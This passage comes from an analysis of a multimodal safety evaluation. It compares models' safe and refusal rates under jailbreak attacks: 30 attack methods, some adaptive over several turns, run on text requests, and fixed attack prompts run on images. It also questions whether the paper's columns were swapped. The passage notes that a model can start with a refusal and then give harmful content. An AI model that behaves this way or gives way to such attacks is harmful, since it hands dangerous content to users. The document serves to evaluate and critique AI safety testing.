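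The results differ even more under attack. GPT-5.2's reported safe rate was 54.3% on text and 97.2% with images. For text, the team tried 30 attack methods, some of which adapt to the model's replies over several turns, on each of 100 harmful requests. For images, it used fixed prompts from existing benchmarks because generating new attack images for each model would have taken too long. A model that resists these fixed prompts might still fail against an attacker who adapts.

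Part of this gap may be a mistake in the paper, because the columns for refusals and safe answers may have been swapped in the text results. Every model's refusal rate there is higher than its safe rate, even though a refusal would normally count as safe. Ma and colleagues note that a model can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content, but for GPT-5.2 that would have to happen in at least 26% of all answers. If the columns were swapped, GPT-5.2's safe rate on text was 80.8%, and the gap between text and images shrinks from 43 points to 16.

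With images, GPT-5.2 also scored higher on the attack prompts (97.2%) than on the ordinary benchmarks (92.1%), and Grok scored slightly higher. Attacks are supposed to make a model less safe, so the attack prompts and the benchmarks probably differ in difficulty as well.

Comparisons between models are more reliable because all five were tested on the same prompts in each format. Doubao scored 15.5 points higher than Grok on text but only 4.1 points higher with images. Without BBQ and SIUO, the gap shrinks similarly, from 19.1 points to 3.0. This suggests that Doubao's safety depends more than Grok's on the danger being in the text, although a different choice of benchmarks could change the result.
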